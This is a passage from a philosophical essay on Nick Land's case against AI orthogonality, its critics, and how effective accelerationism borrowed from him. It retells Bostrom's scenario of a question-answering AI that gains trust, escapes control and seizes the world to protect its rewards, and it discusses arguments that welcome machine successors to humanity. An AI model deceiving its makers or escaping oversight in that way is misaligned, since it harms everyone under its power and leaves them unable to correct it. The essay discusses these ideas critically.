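Another reader thought it strangely altruistic to accept humanity's extinction for the sake of better minds, given that people care about morality only because they exist. A defender of Land replied that it didn't feel altruistic to him, since intelligence mattered more to him than species. That preference is coherent, but "Will-to-Think" doesn't show that rejecting it would be irrational.

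### Does everything we want lead through Pythia?

Finally, Land argues that a superior mind would handle any problem better, so anyone who takes a problem seriously should first try to create superior minds. In his view, the route to whatever people want goes through Pythia, and he concludes that "what we really want, is Pythia".

Reza Negarestani, an Iranian philosopher, calls this a non sequitur in Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025). He needs oxygen to write, but it doesn't follow that he really wants oxygen rather than writing. He thinks Land changes the meaning of "want" partway through the argument, from having a goal to having to go through something to reach it. Negarestani adds that if Pythia were an unavoidable step, people should demand the right to contest it or find a way around it.

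Pythia might not even be a useful means. A superior mind solves other people's problems only if it is trying to, and Land's own example shows how it could pursue something else. In "Pythia Unbound" he retells one of Bostrom's scenarios, in which an AI rewarded for answering questions wins its makers' trust, escapes their control and takes over the world to protect its rewards. Land cheers the machine on, urging it to forget the rewards as well and turn the solar system into machinery for thought.

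The oracle in this story gives excellent answers until it has a better way to achieve its goal. That goal is trivial, and the oracle keeps it however intelligent it becomes, as Bostrom would expect. The will-to-think appears in the story only as Land's advice to the machine.

Land has a better defence in his claim that history is already moving this way. People with very different aims build general thinking machines because they find them useful, and he had argued in "Monkey Business" that tools can come to dominate the purposes they once served. This may be a good forecast. But all the drivers in a city may depend on one bridge without wanting it for its own sake, and their dependence doesn't mean they should keep using it when it starts to collapse.

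### Negarestani's wider charge

Negarestani wrote his first book, *Cyclonopedia* (2008), under Land's influence, then turned to a philosophy based on shared reasoning, as Vincent Le recounts in *Spirit in the Crypt* (2019). More broadly, he objects that Land shields his position from reasons by treating objections as symptoms of human panic or vanity, and then letting competition decide who was right. Negarestani answers that outcompeting a rival doesn't justify anything. Similarly, he argues that prices can't show that an outcome was right, because they reflect scarcity, coercion and unequal information.

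The charge is partly fair. Once someone claims that there is a value above thought, Land sees no point in asking them why, and asks who will win. But he gives an argument before that point, and objections like Dai's apply to it. Evidence can also count for or against his forecast. Negarestani also comes close to treating an opposing view as a symptom when he explains much of Land's appeal by the exhaustion of the left and the resentments of the right.

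Le defends Land. According to Negarestani, Le thinks that superior intelligences would dispel human illusions better than human argument can, and that only time will tell who is right. Negarestani turns Land's own charge of self-contradiction against him, replying that anyone who says this is giving a reason while claiming that reasons are obsolete.

Le's appeal to time would work if both sides had agreed on a test. A weak chess player can't follow a strong program's calculations but can see that it won, because the rules define winning. Time could likewise show which minds survive, but not that they were wiser or better, unless everyone meant survival by those words.

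Negarestani's alternative gives no special place to human biology. He thinks any machine that can bind itself by norms should have the standing of a person and not be treated as a tool. In return, anything with power over others must remain intelligible enough for them to question and correct it. He expects Landians to object that this enslaves the future to the present. A more practical problem is that a superintelligence might have good reasons that no human could follow. Negarestani would refuse to grant it authority, but it might be powerful enough to act anyway.

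### Would anything of value remain?

People who resist Land often argue that value is fragile. On this view, a future that nobody steers by human values would probably contain almost nothing worth having, even by generous standards. Yudkowsky's example is boredom. A civilisation that kept every human value except the dislike of repetition might find one excellent experience and replay it for ever.

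The argument may apply to people as well as machines. Two people's values differ in many small ways, and if small differences are disastrous when a very powerful mind acts on them, a future built on one person's values could be nearly worthless to another. Someone who finds that implausible has some reason to doubt that a future built on a machine's values must be worthless.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* gives a Landian answer. Lumpenspace grants that present-day human morality is fragile, but denies that a universe without it would be empty of value. If value includes richer understanding, agency and beauty, things other than human brains may be able to produce it.

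This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks only humans could create value, but it is less reassuring about Pythia. Pythia's priority is intelligence, and lumpenspace's list includes beauty, which a mind under competitive pressure might drop if it brought no advantage. Consciousness could be lost for the same reason. Bostrom has imagined a civilisation full of technological marvels in which nobody is conscious, and compared it to a Disneyland with no children. If intelligence can grow without consciousness, Land's preferred future might be like that.

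Taylor thinks good and bad outcomes would differ less than they seem to, at least for a while. A Friendly AI and a paperclip maximiser would both want to turn much of the Earth into computers, harvest the sun's energy and send probes across the galaxy. She thinks they might agree for the next million years or so, and only later disagree about whether to build a utopia or paperclips. She thinks even a Friendly AI might take humans apart and scan them into simulations. But an AI that gave real weight to people's wish to go on living on Earth would act differently from the paperclip maximiser from the first day.

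### Expecting Pythia and opposing it

Some writers share Land's fears about where competition leads but draw the opposite conclusion. The best-known statement of this view is the blogger Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). It uses Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, as a symbol of competition that forces everyone to give up something they value to keep up.

One of Alexander's examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each also produces waste that costs every farm $1 a month, so nobody makes any money. A filter costs $300 a month to run. If all the farms use one, they each earn $700. A farmer who switches his off then earns $999 while the others get $699, so every farmer is tempted to do the same. If they all switch off their filters, they are back at zero. This is a good reply to Land's claim that what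 gets built must first make itself wanted, because the farmers end up with a filthy lake that none of them wanted.

Alexander also discusses how Land and Nyan responded to Gnon, the neoreactionaries' name (from "nature or nature's God") for the forces that punish any society that ignores reality. Land advised complying with Gnon, while Nyan wanted to capture it by building a walled garden in which people could protect what they valued. Alexander doubts that the garden would survive competition from outsiders who sacrificed nothing to protect such values, and he sees no way that complying with Gnon would save human values either. He hopes for a superintelligence that shares human values and is strong enough to end the competition.

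Alexander thus agrees with Land that ordinary politics probably can't hold these forces back, but his own plan depends entirely on value-loading. If value-loading fails, the plan could produce the kind of all-powerful machine he fears. But this risk is a reason to work on the problem or to delay, not a reason to welcome Pythia.

The pseudonymous writer plex takes a similar position in an Effective Altruism Forum post about Pythia, which plex describes as a mind that seeks power and has no other values. Plex thinks Land's work has become more relevant and argues that competition would favour such a mind. Even a singleton might not be safe, because its parts could start to compete with one another. Plex expects Pythia to kill everyone on Earth and waste the universe's potential, and wants to avoid that outcome.

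Plex hopes that an aligned superintelligence could be what physicists call metastable, meaning that it could last for a very long time although a more stable state exists. It might check itself for changes in its values and restore an earlier copy if they had changed. Plex thinks that today's methods, including training by reward and using AIs to watch other AIs, are far from sufficient for this, and that something more rigorous is needed. Weakly aligned AI systems might help to find it, but plex warns against automating the research without first knowing how to use it. No one knows whether such checks could hold for billions of years, but they would only have to make errors rare enough, and an agent that valued its goals would have good reason to keep improving the checks.

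## What did effective accelerationism take from Land?

Alexander and plex read Land's account of competition as a warning. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that accepts part of that account and welcomes what it describes. Its members want AI to develop as fast as possible, with markets rather than governments deciding what gets built. The founders borrowed Land's older idea that capitalism is a kind of intelligence with its own momentum, but there is very little sign that they used his posts on orthogonality.

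### The founding texts

In May 2022 a Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced effective accelerationism (e/acc) as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere", according to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis. In 2023 Forbes revealed that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members worry about AI.

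Verdon and another founder, the pseudonymous bayeslord, described their motives in an online conversation with the investor Marc Andreessen, transcribed as *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). Verdon wanted an optimistic culture for talented friends who had become depressed about the future, some after reading Yudkowsky. Bayeslord was alarmed by Bostrom's 2019 paper on the "vulnerable world hypothesis", and took it to recommend global surveillance and a world government. So Bostrom was an early target of e/acc because of his views on government rather than the orthogonality thesis.

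Beff Jezos and bayeslord set out the theory in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (July 2022). They start from the physical claim that matter tends to arrange itself so as to capture energy, which they say gives rise to life, then evolution, then intelligence. In their account, companies and states are larger organisms that compete for resources, and capitalism is also a form of intelligence because it directs resources to the useful ones. They argue that capitalism is too complicated for regulators to steer, so people should let it adapt and help it towards a "technocapital singularity".

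Land is named once, in a footnote that credits him with emphasising the idea of capitalism as intelligence. He gets no credit for the phrase "technocapital singularity", although it appears in the first sentence of his 1994 essay "Meltdown".

In the 2023 conversation, Andreessen warned that he was no expert, then offered to "channel my inner Nick Land". He summarized Land as saying that science, technology and finance combined a few centuries ago and started an intelligence explosion outside any single person's head. In this account, companies were crude AIs, and engineers are now building real ones. Amjad Masad, head of the software company Replit, added that for Land this process might not benefit humanity, whereas e/acc saw it as something that "keeps giving". Andreessen said "It's actually good", and Masad agreed that this was the "effective" part of effective accelerationism.

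In his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published that October, Andreessen credits Land with the term "techno-capital machine" and insists that the machine works for people. Sobchak notes in *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'* that Andreessen also lists Land as a "patron saint".

### Did anyone use the posts on orthogonality?

We can't tell from the documents what the founders had read. Bayeslord said the founders had avoided spelling out their ideas, partly because they were too busy to write 50,000-word rebuttals for LessWrong, and had found that this gave critics less to attack. A missing citation is therefore weak evidence that they hadn't read a work, but there is no positive evidence that they had.

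*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* never mentions orthogonality. Its claim that higher forms of intelligence will be "naturally statistically favored" resembles Land's argument from selection, but its stated sources are the physicist Jeremy England and the statistician Ronald Fisher. Masad came close to another of Land's themes when he suggested that it might be immoral to make a general intelligence "a prisoner or slave to our imagination", but he was drawing on the physicist David Deutsch.

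Wolf Tivy, a critic of e/acc, makes the clearest use of the posts in *Make Yourself Human Again* (Palladium, 2023), which quotes both "Monkey Business" and "Will-to-Think". Land had once called Tivy a "monkey socialist" for wanting the economy to keep serving human purposes, and Tivy concedes that Land was right about most of it.

Tivy then turns one of Land's questions against the people who dream of serving the machine. In "Will-to-Think" Land asks whether a mind that restrains its own thinking could outperform one that doesn't. Tivy replies that the answer depends largely on what counts as the "self". Someone who gives up family and ambition for intelligence in general may lose to smaller, more selfish agents who keep their gains. This is a good objection to treating Land's forecast as a personal calling, but Land could accept it, since he expects intelligence to grow through selfish competition.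 Tivy advises people to build up their own power and not try to manage the fate of mankind. This does nothing about the danger that AI could end the species, which he takes seriously.

### Energy and order

The physics in the founding text deserves a closer look, because e/acc leans on it where Land leaned on Darwin. England's work builds on a relation between how likely a small system is to follow some path and how likely it is to retrace that path afterwards:

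P(forwards) / P(backwards) = e^(Q/kT)

Here Q is the heat the system releases, T is the temperature of its surroundings, and k is Boltzmann's constant. If Q is ten times kT, the path is about 22,000 times more likely than its reversal. Beff Jezos and bayeslord conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more energy and turns it into more entropy.

That is a much stronger claim than the relation supports. The relation compares a change with its own reversal, and doesn't show which of two futures is more likely. A burning library releases heat, and its ashes will never turn back into books, but that doesn't make a library more likely to burn than not.

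Even if the universe did favour such futures, people might have good reason to resist. A commenter on the founding text imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the "will of the universe" is for her body to nourish younger living things. A critic in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *What are some good critiques of e/acc* raised the same problem, and reports that supporters answered that anyone who fights the universe will lose. That answer, if true, gives people a reason to stop resisting but no reason to welcome the outcome.

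Land started instead from local reductions in entropy. In his post "Extropy" he treats such a reduction as what it means for anything to work, and as the nearest thing to an objective value. His view is compatible with effective accelerationism's as physics, because any pocket of order has to export entropy. A refrigerator, for example, keeps its contents cold by heating the kitchen.

Land and Verdon have different standards of success. Verdon wants civilisation to climb the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they use. If engineers invented a chip that did the same thinking with a tenth of the electricity, Land could count that as progress immediately. On the Kardashev scale, it would count only once somebody used the saved electricity, though Verdon would no doubt expect that to happen. Both men still have to explain why anyone should value what they measure, and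 Land's "Extropy" has the same gap between what works and what is good.

The e/acc argument for markets has a firmer mathematical basis. According to Fisher's theorem, selection raises a population's average fitness faster when fitness varies more. For example, if one of two equally large companies grows by 10% a year and the other doesn't grow, their combined growth is 5% in the first year. By the second year, the faster company makes up about 52% of the total, so combined growth rises to about 5.2%. If both had grown by 5% a year, combined growth would have stayed at 5%. Verdon and bayeslord infer that regulation slows progress by making everyone do the same thing.

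But "fitness" here means growth, regardless of what is growing or who benefits. The calculation also assumes that one company's failure doesn't destroy the other. Verdon admitted that more variety brings "more potential for downside", but weighed this against the potential for upside. That bet is sensible for restaurants, but for a technology that might kill everyone, it depends on how likely the disaster is, which can't be worked out from Fisher's theorem.

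### Who is supposed to benefit?

Supporters of e/acc disagree about this. According to a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *What is up with e/acc*, most of them simply like new technology, expect it to give people longer and better lives, and see a ban on AI much as they would see a ban on penicillin. Another commenter disagreed, replying that many supporters, apparently including Verdon, talk more openly about AI as humanity's successor.

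The founding text is closer to the second group. It professes "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and says that consciousness will have to move into machines to reach the stars. It adds that if each of our ancestor species had feared its own offshoots, humans would never have existed.

Effective accelerationists are counting on the successors being conscious. In *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a defender of Verdon says that he doesn't expect murderous AI because a world with less consciousness would have less value. But an outcome can be bad and still happen. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* has a better argument, which is that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would be at an evolutionary disadvantage. If this were true, it would answer Bostrom's fear of a dazzling civilisation with nobody conscious in it. *Notes* posits that consciousness appears once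 intelligence passes some threshold, but gives no reason to think that consciousness helps a mind compete.

Land doesn't share e/acc's confidence that markets will keep AI friendly, and he makes no promises to humans. That confidence has some basis, since companies make money by selling people what they want. But this holds only as long as people have money and can switch to another product or turn the AI off. The accelerationists whom Tivy calls "honest extinctionists" told him that technology has been good for humans because nothing else was as intelligent as they were. Past benefits such as penicillin are weak evidence about what happens once that changes. Anyone who takes from Land the idea that capitalism has its own momentum needs a further reason to think it will go on serving people.

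### Helping along what nobody can stop

Supporters of e/acc want people to act. Verdon urged engineers stuck in large companies to quit and start their own, and promised that the techno-capital machine would reward them. By contrast, Land's *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* warns readers that accelerationism predicts they will be "too slow to deal with it coherently". In 2025, Land told Sobchak, "You can't command the process, but you can move with it."

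The contrast is smaller than it looks. Bayeslord also said that acceleration was built into how the universe works, and Land is less sure that nothing can stop it than his reputation suggests. In *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, the interviewer, Vincent Lê, suggested that humanity is on a track it can't leave, and that politics can only change the speed. Land told him he had it "exactly right", but also said that during his neoreactionary years politics had seemed to be destroying capitalism. He thinks that Chinese society was extremely good at preventing capitalism for a long time, and might contain it again if China faced no serious rivals.

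Land compares the puzzle to Calvinism, in which God has settled everything and people must still act as though they could fail. He gives priority to the idea that everything is settled, but his historical examples suggest otherwise. If a society held capitalism back for centuries, people who want to hold back Pythia are not obviously wasting their time, although they would have to do it everywhere at once.

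### Is e/acc a watered-down Land?

Mother Jones names Land first among the academic forerunners of effective accelerationism (e/acc) and calls the movement intellectually hollow. The critic Thomas Murphy has called it a diluted version of Land. Mattie Colquhoun, who came to accelerationism through Land's former colleague Mark Fisher, saw it as a name for revolutionary feeling. Colquhoun's 2023 post *Effective Accelerationism* accuses e/acc of removing that feeling entirely. Colquhoun took the argument further on an episode of the podcast Acid Horizon. The episode, *Effective Accelerationism*, subtitled "Nick Land for Tech Bros", accused Andreessen of misunderstanding the thinkers he cites.

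Some supporters answer that e/acc never set out to be faithful to Land. *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* traces e/acc's concerns to the extropian mailing lists, where an earlier generation of technology enthusiasts discussed mind uploading, nanotechnology and settling space. On this view, Land is one influence among several. Andreessen and Masad also said that they were departing from him. The criticism is fairer when applied to the manifesto, which borrows Land's phrase for the machine and reverses his view of whom it serves without arguing against him.

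Land seems not to mind, and has expressed support for e/acc. His conversation with Lê about communists who want to speed up capitalism suggests why. These communists think acceleration will abolish human labour. Land disagrees with their theory, but if they recommend acceleration, he said, "then I'm your brother". He doesn't care that they expect a different outcome. By that test, a venture capitalist who supports acceleration but misreads him is also an ally.

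### Land's return

Land now has more readers in the technology industry than he did when he wrote the posts. After *Xenosystems* came out in 2024, small presses published several more collections, including *Outsideness* and *Occult Xenosystems* in 2025. Matthew d'Ancona, in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, writes that every self-respecting "tech bro" owns a well-thumbed copy of *Fanged Noumena*, Land's collected earlier writings. He is exaggerating, and owning a book of 1990s theory is little evidence of anyone's view of orthogonality. The art magazine Spike connects the revival with politics, because the American vice-president, JD Vance, turned out to be a reader of Land's blog.

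In February 2026 Tivy hosted a party for Land in San Francisco, at a mansion that guests said belonged to the founder of the image-generation company Midjourney. The musician Grimes was there, and Land met Yarvin for the first time. According to VICE's *Sunset on the Dark Enlightenment*, Land took questions for about an hour on Gnostic Calvinism, simulation theory and the inevitability of human death. He then said that he would still love to see the world break up into tiny experimental states, but that nobody expected it soon.

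The most careful recent defence of Land comes from Lê, who rejects e/acc. In his 2026 essay *The No-Human Future*, he says that two groups of accelerationists are wrong, those who hope to build a white ethnostate from the ashes of society and those who expect technology to bring something like paradise. He argued to Land that every agent with a goal has to use means and find out through competition which means work best. He concludes that improving the means is the real end of any intelligence, and that Bostrom and Omohundro recognised half of this when they described instrumental goals.

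This is a more systematic version of Land's case against orthogonality, and Negarestani's objection about oxygen applies to it too. Land agreed with most of what Lê said. His reservation was that libertarians had been equally certain that only capitalism made sense, and had watched governments do something else.
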